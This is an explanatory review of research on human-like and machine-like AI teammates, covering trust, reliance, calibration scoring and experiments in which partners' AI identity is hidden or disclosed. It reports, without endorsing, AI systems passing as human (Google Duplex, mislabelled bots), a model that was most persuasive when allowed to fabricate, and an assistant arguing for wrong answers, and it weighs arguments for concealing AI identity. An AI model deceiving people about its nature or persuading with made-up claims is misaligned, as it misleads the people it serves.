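# Human-like and machine-like AI teammates: effects on trust, reliance and team performance

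## What the studies mean by human-like, trust and calibration

An AI teammate is an AI system that has its own role in a shared task, acting alongside or advising one or more people. It might suggest a diagnosis to a dermatologist or play a position in a cooperative game. Its designers can give it a human name, face, voice and friendly manner and train it to act as a person would, or they can leave it machine-like. Researchers study how these choices affect the team's results and whether people follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

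Designers can easily give an AI a name or a warmer tone, and developers often want people to trust a product so that they will use it. But a feature that makes people follow the AI more often will make them follow its mistakes as well as its correct answers, unless it also helps them tell the two apart. This is also difficult for people who work with AI, because an assistant that seems considerate may still be inaccurate.

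Much depends on what a study counts as "human-like" and what it counts as "trust". Researchers use both words for several different things.

### Four ways an AI can resemble a person

A human-like cue is a feature of an AI that resembles a person's. Anthropomorphism is the user's attribution of human qualities to the AI. Some writers use "anthropomorphism" for both, including Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025), who define it in *Humanizing Machines* as a process in which designers put in the cues and users respond to them. Separate terms are more useful for reading experiments, because a cue may not make the AI seem any more human.

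The simplest way to make an AI teammate seem more or less human-like is to change how it is introduced. A designer can give it a person's name, and an experimenter can tell participants that their partner is a human when it is a program, or the reverse. The identity label is what participants are told their partner is, whether or not that is true. Researchers can change the label without changing the partner's behaviour. In a Wizard of Oz study, a hidden person plays the part of the AI, so the label is "AI" but the behaviour is human.

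An AI can also look or sound like a person. Xiao and colleagues call such features perceptual cues and arrange them by realism, from two dots for eyes to a face with anatomically accurate muscles.

An AI with no face or voice can still converse in a very human-like way through plain text, so conversation is a separate aspect of human-likeness. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) lists 14 human-like behaviours in four groups: claims to be a person, claims to have a body, expressions of inner states, and attempts to build a relationship with the user.

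Finally, an AI can act in the task as a person would. A game-playing agent that has no face and does not converse may still choose the moves a human partner would choose and make some of the same errors. Xiao and colleagues put behaviour in one category and signs of reasoning, such as expressed doubt or self-correction, in another. They have no category for the identity label because they classify what designers build into a system.

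A finding about one kind of human-like cue need not hold for another, and a cue's effect can change when it is combined with others. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) describes tests of chatbots with three kinds of cue: identity (such as a name), verbal (such as small talk) and nonverbal (such as typing indicators and emoticons). Nonverbal cues made the chatbot seem less human on their own, but more human when combined with a name or a human way of talking. The paper also describes a 2018 experiment by Araujo, who compared a chatbot called Jamie that wrote informally with one that had a machine-style name and wrote formally. Participants attributed more human qualities to Jamie, but because the chatbots differed in both name and language, we cannot tell which mattered.

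*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the effect of behaviour from that of the label. Participants discussed reasoning questions with either another participant or GPT-5, a language model made by OpenAI, and the instructions called both "an advisor". Participants ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time when it was GPT-5 and 65% of the time when it was a person. The label cannot explain that gap, because it was the same for both. Participants' beliefs about whether the adviser was an AI are harder to rule out as a cause, because 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 recognised it as one. However, those who talked to a person guessed no better than chance, and their guess made no detectable difference to whether they were persuaded. A more likely explanation is what the advisers wrote, as GPT-5's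 messages were about four times as long as those from people.

### Trust, reliance and team performance

Subjective trust is how much people say they trust the AI. Researchers usually measure it with one of many questionnaires. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve, which have between 3 and 40 items. One widely used scale includes both "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity". Everett and colleagues call the first trust in performance and the second moral trust. The distinction matters here because a friendly manner could plausibly raise ratings of moral trust without making the AI more accurate.

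Reliance is how often people follow the AI's advice or hand work to it. Some papers call it behavioural trust or dependence. A common measure is the agreement fraction, the share of a person's final decisions that match the AI's. Another is the switch fraction, which is how often people who disagree with the AI in their first answer change to its answer after seeing its advice. Economists' trust games instead measure trust by how much money a player sends to a partner, who may or may not return it. Everett and colleagues doubt that the game works well with AI partners, because an AI is unlikely to value money as people do.

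Team performance is the measured result of the person and the AI working together, such as accuracy, points or quality of output. A team's score is hard to interpret unless it is compared with the scores of the person alone and the AI alone. Researchers call it complementarity when the team beats both.

Subjective trust and reliance often do not rise and fall together, so a questionnaire cannot reliably stand in for observed behaviour. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies of automation and found that the average correlation between the two across people was "quite low". In experiments that varied the automation's reliability, they found that trust ratings rose with reliability twice as fast as reliance did. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) had participants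 identify colours with an aid whose accuracy either climbed from 50% to 100% or fell from 100% to 50%. Reliance followed the aid's accuracy, but trust ratings did not differ between the two groups. Across the two papers, neither measure was consistently more sensitive to the automation's reliability.

The link between trust and reliance is sometimes stronger. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, found a correlation of .425 between trust and following the AI's advice, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports the same figures but labels the trust scale a measure of "subjective reliance". A reader could easily mistake this one result for two, one about trust and the other about subjective reliance.

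People can also rely heavily on a system they say they distrust. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) complained of the AI's invented facts, shallow reasoning and weak mathematics, but still used it a great deal. Jones and colleagues measured both reliance and stated trust in one experiment. Some participants had four conversations with an AI assistant that argued for the wrong answer every time, and saw the correct answer after each one. On a fifth question, 61% still adopted its answer. Afterwards they rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7. However, participants had been unsure about the fifth question, and the researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. In a later experiment, participants had initially answered the last question correctly and with confidence, and only 21% switched to the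 AI's answer.

### Calibration and d-prime

Calibration is how closely a person's reliance on an AI matches the AI's actual reliability in each case. Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Everett and colleagues define calibrated trust as trust appropriate to how trustworthy the system is, but a person could meet that standard overall and still accept the wrong pieces of advice, which is why the match has to be judged case by case.

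One way to score calibration comes from signal detection theory, a method for measuring how well someone tells a signal from noise. Here right advice is the signal. A hit is accepting right advice and a false alarm is accepting wrong advice. The score, called d-prime, is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. A d-prime of zero means the person accepts right and wrong advice at the same rate, which is no better than chance. Higher values mean the person is better at telling right advice from wrong.

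Suppose an AI is right in 70 of 100 cases, and three users handle its advice differently. Rejecting the advice means working the case out alone, which may still lead to the AI's answer. Each user is right in 60% of the cases where they reject the advice.

| User | Right advice accepted (of 70) | Wrong advice accepted (of 30) | d-prime | Right answers after rejecting advice | Team score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
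| A | 70 | 30 | undefined | none rejected | 70 |
| B | 49 | 21 | 0 | 18 of 30 | 67 |
| C | 63 | 6 | about 2.1 | about 19 of 31 | about 82 |

In this example, the AI is right 70% of the time and each user would score 60% alone. User A accepts all of the AI's advice, so the team also scores 70%. User B accepts 70% of the right advice and 70% of the wrong advice. B's choices are unrelated to whether the advice is right, although they look well calibrated because B's acceptance rate matches the AI's accuracy. The team scores 67%, which is below the AI alone. User C accepts 90% of the right advice and 20% of the wrong advice, and the team outscores both the AI alone and the user alone.

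B accepts 70 pieces of advice and C accepts 69, yet their scores differ by 15 points, so an acceptance rate cannot show calibration. A cue that changes only how often people accept advice can therefore improve scores only to a limited extent. With a d-prime of zero, the expected score in this example stays between 60 and 70 whatever the acceptance rate. In a yes-or-no task, where rejecting the AI's answer means choosing the opposite one, the gap between B and C would be wider, with B scoring 58 and C 87.

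*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) makes a similar distinction in general terms between the performance people lose by following the AI too much or too little and the performance they lose by failing to tell cases apart. In the example, B would gain 3 points by accepting everything and 15 by telling cases apart as well as C does.

User A's d-prime cannot be calculated because z is infinite when a rate is exactly 0 or 1. A usual remedy is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses this correction when measuring a different skill, telling AI teammates from human ones. The correction gives user A a d-prime of about 0.3, even though A did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The result is positive because there are more right answers than wrong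 ones, so a small positive d-prime is weak evidence of skill in someone who accepts nearly everything.

Studies also differ over which cases they count. The example counts all 100, including those in which the user would have given the AI's answer anyway. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) count only cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first, so that they don't mistake coincidental agreement for reliance. Across ten datasets, with tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to spotting fake videos, people accepted correct opposing advice 34% of the time and rejected incorrect opposing advice 80% of the time. Those two averages give a d-prime of only about 0.4. For four of the datasets, Berger and colleagues had to infer the rates by comparing people who saw advice with others who did not. They also measured response bias, a person's general tendency to accept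 or reject advice whatever its quality, and found that people leaned towards rejection. Most of these people were under-relying. Since the AI was right 77% of the time, a cue that made them more willing to accept its advice might have helped them even without better discrimination.

How well people discriminate between accurate and inaccurate assistants also depends on whether they learn which advice was right. When Jones and colleagues showed participants the correct answers, 67% later followed an assistant that had always been right and 21% followed one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, 38% followed the assistant that had always been right and 48% followed the one that had always been wrong, which was not a reliable difference.

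### What researchers actually measure

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed how studies measure appropriate reliance, their term for following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. They write that the "vast majority" of earlier studies measured trust instead, but give no number. They kept 22 of the 729 results from their search. They excluded several studies that recorded only accuracy, agreement or switching, because those measures could not show whether reliance was appropriate. They also excluded theoretical papers, literature reviews and work without human participants, so the 707 exclusions are not a count of studies that failed to measure appropriate reliance.

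Even the 22 studies that passed do not all use the same measures. Sixteen report the accuracy of final decisions, 13 report over-reliance and only 8 report under-reliance. Ten report relative AI reliance, which is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Nine report relative self-reliance, which is how often people kept their answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. In a two-option task, relative AI reliance is the hit rate as Berger and colleagues count it, and relative self-reliance is one minus their false-alarm rate, so the 34% and 80% above are figures of the same kind.

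Studies can also differ in what they count as over-reliance. Suppose a person gives a wrong answer, sees the AI give the same wrong answer and keeps it. The older method counts this as over-reliance because the final answer matches bad advice. Studies that count only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed leave it out, because the advice changed nothing. Two experiments could therefore report different rates of over-reliance even if people behaved identically in both.

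## Why human-likeness might help or harm a team

Several theories predict how people will respond to a human-like AI, but they differ on which cues matter and whether the effect is good or bad. Most come from research on politeness, liking and social presence rather than joint work, so they rarely address calibration directly, and we usually have to infer what they imply for a team's results.

### Social rules applied to computers

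The best-known theory is Computers Are Social Actors (CASA), which Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves, Youngme Moon and others developed in the 1990s. They argued that people automatically apply social rules to any machine that gives social cues, such as using language, responding to the user or filling a role that people usually fill. Reeves and Nass attributed this to human brains having evolved when only living creatures behaved socially, which left them with no separate automatic response to social cues from machines.

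A human-like cue could change people's behaviour without their consciously anthropomorphising the computer. *It doesn't matter what you are!* (von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues, 2010) reports that participants in the CASA experiments denied treating computers socially and said it would be inappropriate. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) called such social responses mindless and expected more of them when computers had more human characteristics.

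Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, applied the theory to teams. They asked 56 students to rank 12 items by importance for survival in a desert, discuss each item with a computer and then rank them again. They told half the students that they and the computer would receive the same evaluation, and the other half that only their own work would count. They also told half the students in each group that they were on the "blue team" with the "blue computer". Students who shared an evaluation with the computer felt more like part of a team, thought its information was better and moved their rankings closer to the computer's. The team name had no detectable effect.

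This is weak evidence that a human-like computer makes a better teammate. The computer gave the same information in every condition, so the effect came from the shared evaluation, which a plainly machine-like system could also have. The program produced the computer's ranking by rearranging the student's own, for instance by putting the student's second item fifth, so the ranking was not an expert opinion. Nass and colleagues measured how far students moved towards that ranking, but not whether their final answers were better.

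More recent evidence raises doubts about CASA. In a 1994 experiment with 20 participants, people rated a computer tutor 5.6 out of 10 when the same computer asked for the rating and 4.5 when a different computer asked, as if being polite to the first. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the experiment with 132 people and found an average of 5.7 in both conditions. Heyselaar suggests that the effect holds only while a technology is new, although Reeves and Nass had claimed that experience made no difference. Participants may instead have been polite to both computers because they now assume computers share data.

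*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* predicts that CASA still applies to chatbots because they are newer than desktop computers and give richer social cues. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a revised theory in which people gradually learn separate social habits for machines. If that is right, the effect of a human-like cue in a one-hour experiment may not last in a team that works together for months.

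CASA predicts that human-like cues will raise trust and reliance even when everyone knows the partner is an AI, but it gives no reason to expect people to get better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

### Believing the partner is human

The threshold model of social influence, developed by Jim Blascovich and colleagues, gives more weight to what people believe about their partner. In this model, a virtual character has social influence if users think a person controls it, even when its behaviour is crude. If they think a program controls it, its behaviour has to be very realistic to have the same influence. This difference applies to deliberate responses, while automatic, low-level reactions should be the same in both cases, as Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) explain in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*. Giving an openly labelled AI a first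 name should therefore have little effect under the threshold model, whereas under CASA it could have an effect.

To test the two theories against each other, von der Pütten and colleagues asked participants to talk about themselves to a virtual listener. They varied whether participants believed a person or a program controlled the listener, and whether the listener reacted as they spoke. The results fit CASA better, because the belief made almost no difference, while the reactions changed both how participants rated the listener and how they behaved.

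A later meta-analysis by Felnhofer, Knaust, Weiss and others gives the threshold model more support. It pooled 20 virtual-reality studies with 911 participants. People rated characters they believed to be human 0.65 standard deviations higher on social presence and evaluated them 0.30 standard deviations more favourably, but their behaviour towards the characters did not detectably differ. An identity label might therefore change how people rate a teammate without changing how they behave towards it. However, accepting advice is usually a deliberate choice, so the label might affect it as it affects ratings, even if it doesn't affect automatic behaviours.

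### High expectations of machines

Research on automation starts from what people expect of machines. People who assume a machine is accurate may follow it without checking, which is known as automation bias. When it then makes a visible error, they may abandon it even if it is still more accurate than they are, which is known as algorithm aversion. High expectations would explain both the over-reliance before the error and the under-reliance after it. But not everyone starts with high expectations. Ju and Aral (2026) note in *Collaborating with AI Agents* that earlier experiments found aversion to algorithms in some settings and a preference for them in others.

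People expect other people to make mistakes, so a human-like AI might start with less trust but lose less of it after an error. *Virtual carers for the elderly* reports a finding by de Visser and colleagues that suggests a benefit. Participants complied more appropriately with automated agents that were more human-like.

Whether greater forgiveness helps should depend on the kind of error. If an AI's mistakes are rare and scattered, it makes sense to keep using it after one. But a mistake may reveal a lasting weakness, such as poor performance on one type of case, and then people ought to stop following the AI on those cases.

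The argument also assumes that human-likeness lowers expectations, but it could raise them instead. Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani (2025), in *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?*, describe the view that people expect a very human-like agent to behave like a person, and trust it less when it does not. A natural voice might lead users to expect common sense as well as fluent speech. In that case, human-like cues would make trust fall more steeply after an error.

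### The uncanny valley

The roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970 that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until the robots are almost human and seem eerie. Liking then drops sharply, before rising again for robots that people can barely distinguish from humans. This dip in liking is called the uncanny valley. One explanation is that people notice a mismatch between features, such as a realistic face with a mechanical voice. Another is that the agent fails to meet the expectations its appearance has raised.

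Comparing one human-like design with one machine-like design cannot test this theory, because two points cannot show a dip. Alipour and colleagues discuss two proposed standards, one requiring at least three levels of human-likeness and the other at least five. Researchers also need to measure eeriness directly and check that it comes from near-human features, since people may instead dislike a corpse-like face because it reminds them of death.

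Alipour and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of the uncanny valley and trust. Many found that eeriness reduced trust, but others found no significant effect. Several could not test the relationship because their designs never produced an uncanny valley. Most of the reviewed studies used still images or imagined scenarios, and most measured trust by asking people about it. The review is therefore better evidence about first impressions than about whether people follow an agent's advice while working with it.

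*The uncanny valley effect in embodied conversational agents* (2025) reviewed 29 studies in which people interacted with an on-screen character. In most of them, it was unclear whether an uncanny valley occurred. The reviewers left out characters that looked like machines and studies that measured only task performance, so their results cannot show whether a plainly machine-like character would make a better teammate.

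The uncanny valley theory mainly concerns faces, bodies and voices, but some researchers have extended it to systems that appear to have thoughts and emotions, which could include a text chatbot. If eeriness does make people rely less on an AI, the team will miss correct answers when the AI is accurate, but may benefit when the AI is poor.

### The cost of social habits

Ju and Aral accept the CASA premise that people bring social habits to machines, but think doing so may harm performance. People in human teams soften criticism, seek agreement before acting and avoid overloading colleagues. These habits take time and attention, but they also build trust and make it easier to admit mistakes or suggest untested ideas. Members who know each other well can coordinate with less discussion.

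An AI does not take offence or feel overworked, so Ju and Aral argue that people should do better if they recognise the partner as an AI, give it direct instructions and delegate more. In their experiment on making advertisements, people sent fewer social messages when their partner was an AI. By this argument, a human-like design could harm the team by encouraging people to spend effort on rapport.

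This argument overlooks that the person may benefit from a friendly exchange even if the AI doesn't need one, for example by feeling more comfortable about admitting confusion. Delegation also helps only if the AI is good at the delegated work. Ju and Aral recognise this and expected delegation to help more with text than with choosing images. And if people are losing the habit of treating machines socially, as Heyselaar suggests, the drawback should shrink too.

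### Familiar signals and false impressions

Designers have a reason to use human-like cues, which is that people already know how to read them. Someone who hears "I'm not sure about this one" knows to check the answer, without learning what a confidence score means. Xiao and colleagues want designers to judge human-like features by how effective they are rather than mainly by their risks. They think well-chosen cues can connect what a system can do with what users want from it.

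However, familiar signals are only useful if they mean what people take them to mean. Hesitation in an AI's answers would help users calibrate their trust if the AI hesitated more often when it was wrong. If the designer added hesitation at random to make the AI sound natural, users who relied on it would check answers that were no more likely to be wrong than the rest. *The Embodied Hijack* argues that human-like language leads people to overestimate a system's reliability and mistake fluency for understanding. It also argues that people can know a system has no mind and still experience it as though it had one, so telling them it is an AI may not remove the problem.

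In *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents*, a perspective article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Peter, Riemer and West (2025) argue that recent language models often write more persuasively and empathetically than people, although they have no real empathy. They think calls to resist anthropomorphism will increasingly fail because the systems really do communicate as people do. They ask whether designers should use these abilities or make the systems less human-like.

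Peter, West and Riemer (2025) list easier access to legal and health information and personalised tutoring as benefits of human-like AI in *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans*, an article for general readers. The dangers they describe include manipulation and users disclosing private information. They want companies to tell users when they are dealing with an AI, but doubt this will be enough. They also propose testing and rating how human-like systems are.

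They are mostly concerned with public chatbots, but one of their examples suggests that an AI teammate can be persuasive without being accurate. They cite research by the AI company Anthropic in which its Claude 3 model was most persuasive when it was allowed to make things up.

### From more trust to better teamwork

Arguments for human-like design often assume that trust leads to reliance and reliance leads to better results. Alipour and colleagues, for example, write that users who trust an agent are more likely to follow its recommendations and "ultimately achieve better task outcomes". But trust does not always lead to reliance, and reliance does not always improve results. Alipour and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which people said they trusted a more human-like agent more, but how far they followed its advice depended mainly on how good the advice was.

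The second step depends on how accurate the AI and the person are. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy and *q* the person's accuracy when working alone, and suppose that *q* is the same whether or not the AI is right. A cue changes the share of right advice that the person accepts by Δh and the share of wrong advice by Δf. The team's score then changes by

p(1 − q)Δh − q(1 − p)Δf

The first term covers cases where the AI is right and the person alone would have been wrong, and the second covers the reverse.

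In the earlier example, the AI is right 70% of the time and the person 60%. A cue that makes the person accept 20 percentage points more of both right and wrong advice raises the team's score by 2 points. If the AI is right only 50% of the time, the same cue lowers the score by 2 points. Relying more on the 70% AI can also make the team worse. If acceptance of right advice rises by 10 points and acceptance of wrong advice by 20, the score falls by about 0.8 points.

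The theories predict the following effects, with most of the entries on calibration and performance inferred from what each implies about reliance.

| Theory | Trust and reliance | Calibration | Team performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers Are Social Actors | Human-like cues raise both, even for a known AI | No improvement in telling right advice from wrong | Better if the AI is more accurate than the person, worse if it is less accurate |
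| Threshold model | Believing the partner is human raises stated trust; cues do little for a known AI unless its behaviour is very realistic | No clear prediction | Little change from a name or face alone |
| High expectations of machines | A machine-like AI starts with more trust and loses more after an error | Human-like cues reduce under-reliance after an error, but may prolong over-reliance on a faulty AI | Better if errors are rare and scattered, worse if they reveal a lasting weakness |
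| Uncanny valley | Almost-human designs lower trust and perhaps reliance | More under-reliance on an accurate AI | Worse with an almost-human design if the AI is accurate |
| Cost of social habits | Human-like cues encourage politeness and discourage delegation | No clear prediction | Worse on work the AI does well |

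## Changing only what people are told about the partner

The theories disagree about whether it matters that people believe their partner is human. Researchers can test this by having two groups work with the same program, labelled "AI" for one group and "human" for the other. Because the program's skill and style are identical, any difference between the groups must start with what the participants believed.

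A fuller version of the experiment also varies the partner, so that some participants work with a person and others with a program. The researchers tell half of each group the truth about their partner and tell the other half something false. Comparing participants who had the same partner but were told different things shows the effect of belief, and comparing those who were told the same thing but had different partners shows the effect of the partner's behaviour. Comparing human teams with openly labelled human-AI teams mixes these effects, which is a problem for any meta-analysis that pools such comparisons.

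Participants may remember a label without believing it. If some people in the "human" group suspect that they are dealing with a program, the experiment will underestimate the effect of firmly believing that the partner is human. The partner's behaviour may also differ between the groups once the task begins. A program that responds to how people treat it will act differently towards someone who distrusts it, so a small initial effect of the label can grow as the person and the program react to each other.

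### Advice with a right answer

Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2023), in *Trust in an AI versus a Human teammate*, asked whether people would work better with an AI if they thought it was human. In some conditions they told participants that their teammate was an AI, which was true, and in others they said it was another person. They also varied whether the teammate was good or poor at the task. Participants accepted its decisions more often when they knew it was an AI. Team performance depended on how good the teammate was, and the label made no significant difference. Carnegie Mellon University's project page, *Trust in an AI Versus a Human Teammate*, describes the same pattern in two experiments. Participants solved chess puzzles in one and designed a truss, a framework of bars that carries a load, in the other.

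Participants' ratings of the teammate did not match their behavior. They rated the poor teammate as more competent and helpful when they thought it was human, but across the experiment they accepted fewer decisions from a "human". From the questionnaire alone, a researcher might have concluded that the human label made people more willing to rely on a weak partner. Participants also felt more time pressure with the "human" teammate, perhaps because they did not want to keep someone waiting. That would fit Ju and Aral's argument that social habits take effort.

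It may seem odd that the label changed how often people accepted decisions but not how well the team did. The formula in the previous section suggests why. If a label raises acceptance of right and wrong advice by the same amount, Δ, the change in the team's score simplifies to

(p − q)Δ

where *p* is the AI's accuracy and *q* is the person's. The team gains a little if the AI is more accurate than the person and loses a little if it is less accurate. An experiment could easily miss such small changes, and an average over good and poor teammates could hide both, so the lack of an overall difference does not show that an AI label is harmless when the AI is weak.

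The label probably matters in these tasks because people treat it as a clue to competence. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2021) gave more than 1,100 online workers equivalent suggestions labelled as coming from either an AI or a group of other people. The label mainly affected whether participants heeded a suggestion, and its effect depended on whether they thought humans or AI did better at that task. Once they had decided to heed a suggestion, they used it in much the same way whatever its stated source. Vodrahalli and colleagues call these two stages "activation" and "integration".

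If that is right, people have no fixed preference for advice from machines. They should follow a partner described as human more often on tasks they think humans do better, and the result from Zhang and colleagues should reverse on those tasks.

### Games that depend on goodwill

The label has had the opposite effect in games where each player decides whether to be generous. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, used the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more in that round by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

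In the experiment, 698 people recruited online each played at least 50 rounds with another person or with a program called S++. The program rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection. The experiment used all four combinations of what the partner was and what people were told it was, with 160 to 188 people in each.

People cooperated in 46% of rounds with a bot and 41% with a human. But they cooperated about ten percentage points less when told their partner was a bot, whether or not it was. Bots presented as human got more cooperation than real humans did, but bots identified as bots got less than humans identified as humans for much of the game. That gap closed only because cooperation between humans declined over time.

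The label had no significant effect in the first round. It did in the second, even after the researchers controlled for the partner's first-round move. People may judge the same move less charitably when they think a machine made it. However, the first-round difference was in the same direction and may have been too small to detect. The partner's behaviour mattered more than the label. In the model of second-round choices, the coefficient was 0.98 for the partner having cooperated and 0.47 for the human label.

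The partner's behavior also changed during the game. S++ keeps a running expectation of what it will earn, which starts at the payoff for mutual cooperation and falls when the other player defects. As the expectation falls, the program becomes less likely to attempt mutual cooperation. The expectation fell further when people knew they were playing a bot, because they defected more. The ten-point gap therefore reflects both people's prejudice against bots and the program's reaction to it.

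Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues then told another 190 people that their partner was a bot, but that the data suggested they would do better if they treated it like a human. These people behaved much like those who were told only that their partner was a bot.

A larger and more recent experiment found a similar reluctance with a language model. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025), 2,905 people played five economic games in which ChatGPT could decide for one of the two players, who still received the money. When ChatGPT's role was disclosed, the other player made two choices in each game, one in case the partner decided and one in case ChatGPT did.

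| Game and choice | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game: trusts the partner | 74% | 62% |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperates | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt (a safe small reward or a larger one that needs both players): cooperates | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game (both win by picking the same item): picks the most popular item | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum game (one player proposes a split, the other can reject it): average offer | 4.81 | 4.53 |

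Previous experience with ChatGPT did not significantly reduce the losses, so the reaction may not be due only to unfamiliarity. Tailoring ChatGPT's choices to the preferences of the person it represented did not help either.

People were mostly wrong to be so defensive. Petrova (2026) reports in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* that ChatGPT tended to make cooperative and generous choices. But in the coordination game it rarely picked the popular answer, so people had good reason to find it unpredictable there.

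Asking for both choices side by side may have exaggerated the gap by inviting people to treat the AI differently. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found an effect between separate groups that each saw only one label. The games were also one-off encounters between strangers, and Petrova notes that people might adapt to an AI they met repeatedly.

People did adapt in three experiments by Jiang (2025), in which 975 participants could choose their partners. The bots were more generous than the humans, but people did not favour them when their identity was hidden, and wrongly credited humans with some of the bots' behaviour. When the bots were labelled, people chose them less at first, but gradually came to choose them more often than humans as they learned how each type of partner behaved. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each person saw only one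 partner and one label, so they could not compare bots with humans.

### Competence and goodwill

The type of task may explain these opposite results. Someone deciding whether to accept a teammate's chess move needs to know whether the teammate is good at chess, and many people expect a machine to be. Deciding whether to cooperate involves judging whether the partner will be fair, and also caring about being fair in return. Everett and colleagues draw a similar distinction between trust in performance and moral trust.

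The questionnaire that Dvorak and colleagues gave after the games supports this account. On scales from 0 to 4, participants rated the AI 2.08 and humans 2.25 for trustworthiness and cooperation. They rated their own concern for equality at 2.99 when the AI decided and 3.26 when a person did. The second difference is surprising because a real person received the money in both cases. In the prisoner's dilemma with a bot, a player could reasonably think that defecting hurt nobody, but here people were less generous even though a human would bear the cost.

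The explanation has not been fully tested, because none of these studies gave the same people both an advice task and a cooperation game with the same partner. The studies also used very different programs. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues, for example, collected their data in late 2017 and early 2018 with a bot that could only choose moves.

Neither set of results fits all the theories. The threshold model predicts that a partner will have more influence if people think it is human. This happened in the games but not in the chess and truss tasks. The idea that people expect a lot from machines fits the advice results better, and would also explain why people judged a poor AI more harshly than an equally poor "human".

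Most of these experiments paired one person with one partner, so the results may not carry over to larger teams. Eleni Georganta and Anna-Sophie Ulfert ran two experiments using an online team task, the first with 494 participants from a German university. They compared AI and human teammates on perceived trustworthiness, perceived similarity to the participant, and trust. The psychology news site PsyPost reports that the difference in trust depended on team size. Because these are measures of subjective trust, we can't infer from them whether people in larger teams would also follow an AI more or less often.

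### Should an AI pass as human?

The prisoner's dilemma results give designers a reason to hide that a partner is an AI. If people cooperate less with a partner they know to be a machine, and earn less as a result, they might prefer not to know. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues considered this possibility, using the example of Google Duplex, an automated assistant that booked appointments by phone and said "um" and "ah" like a person.

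But nobody can agree to a machine passing as human at the time, because asking for permission would reveal that it is a machine. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues therefore argue that people would have to agree on a general policy in advance. They compare it to orchestras that hold auditions out of the jury's sight so that jurors cannot be swayed by who is playing. They also note that the comparison fails in part, because blind auditions make hiring fairer to the musicians, whereas nobody owes fairness to a machine, and hiding its nature may conflict with respect for the people who deal with it. Another difference is that jurors know something is being hidden from them, while people dealing with the machine may not.

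The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt told Nature Middle East (2019) that people should have a right to know whether they are interacting with a machine in most situations, or at least wherever it could cause material or psychological harm. Virginia Dignum, who leads an AI ethics group at Umeå University, praised the experiment in Scientific American but wanted to see the trade-off tested in other settings.

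In advice tasks, hiding that a partner is an AI has little benefit. Zhang and colleagues found that people accepted an AI's decisions more often when they knew it was an AI, and that deceiving them did not improve the team's results. They concluded that designers should be cautious about such deception. Jiang's results add a practical objection, since people who don't know which partners are bots cannot learn what bots are like. The gain from deception in the prisoner's dilemma also doesn't account for any trust people would lose if they found out.

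Dvorak and colleagues tested partial disclosure. In some conditions, participants knew that the other player might have handed the decision to ChatGPT, but not whether that had happened. They behaved much as they did towards a known human. An index of how far their choices raised payoffs averaged 0.71, compared with 0.69 towards a known human and 0.65 towards a known AI. Participants also expected others to delegate, so they were not simply assuming that every partner was human.

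A general notice that AI may be involved might therefore preserve cooperation without lying to anyone. It would not satisfy Mittelstadt's right to know, and it might encourage more people to use the AI. Players delegated 41% of decisions to the AI when their partner could not tell, compared with 38% when the partner could. Petrova, however, worries that disclosure rules such as those in the European Union's AI Act could damage cooperation by making people defensive. The one-off games support that concern, but Jiang's experiments suggest the damage may fade where people can compare partners over time.

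### "Teammate", "support" or "tool"

Companies can also change an AI's label without pretending it is human, and many now call their systems "teammates" or "employees". In the 1996 desert survival experiment by Nass and colleagues, putting a computer on the student's "blue team" had no detectable effect, but today's systems can do far more of what a colleague does.

Harris-Watson, Byun and Larson (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, looked at whether such words change how much of a mind people see in an AI. They measured perceived agency, such as the ability to plan and set goals, and perceived conscious experience, such as having emotions. They also asked people how useful the AI seemed and how easy it seemed to work with. Their trust questionnaire separated cognitive trust, based on competence and reliability, from affective trust, based on a sense of care.

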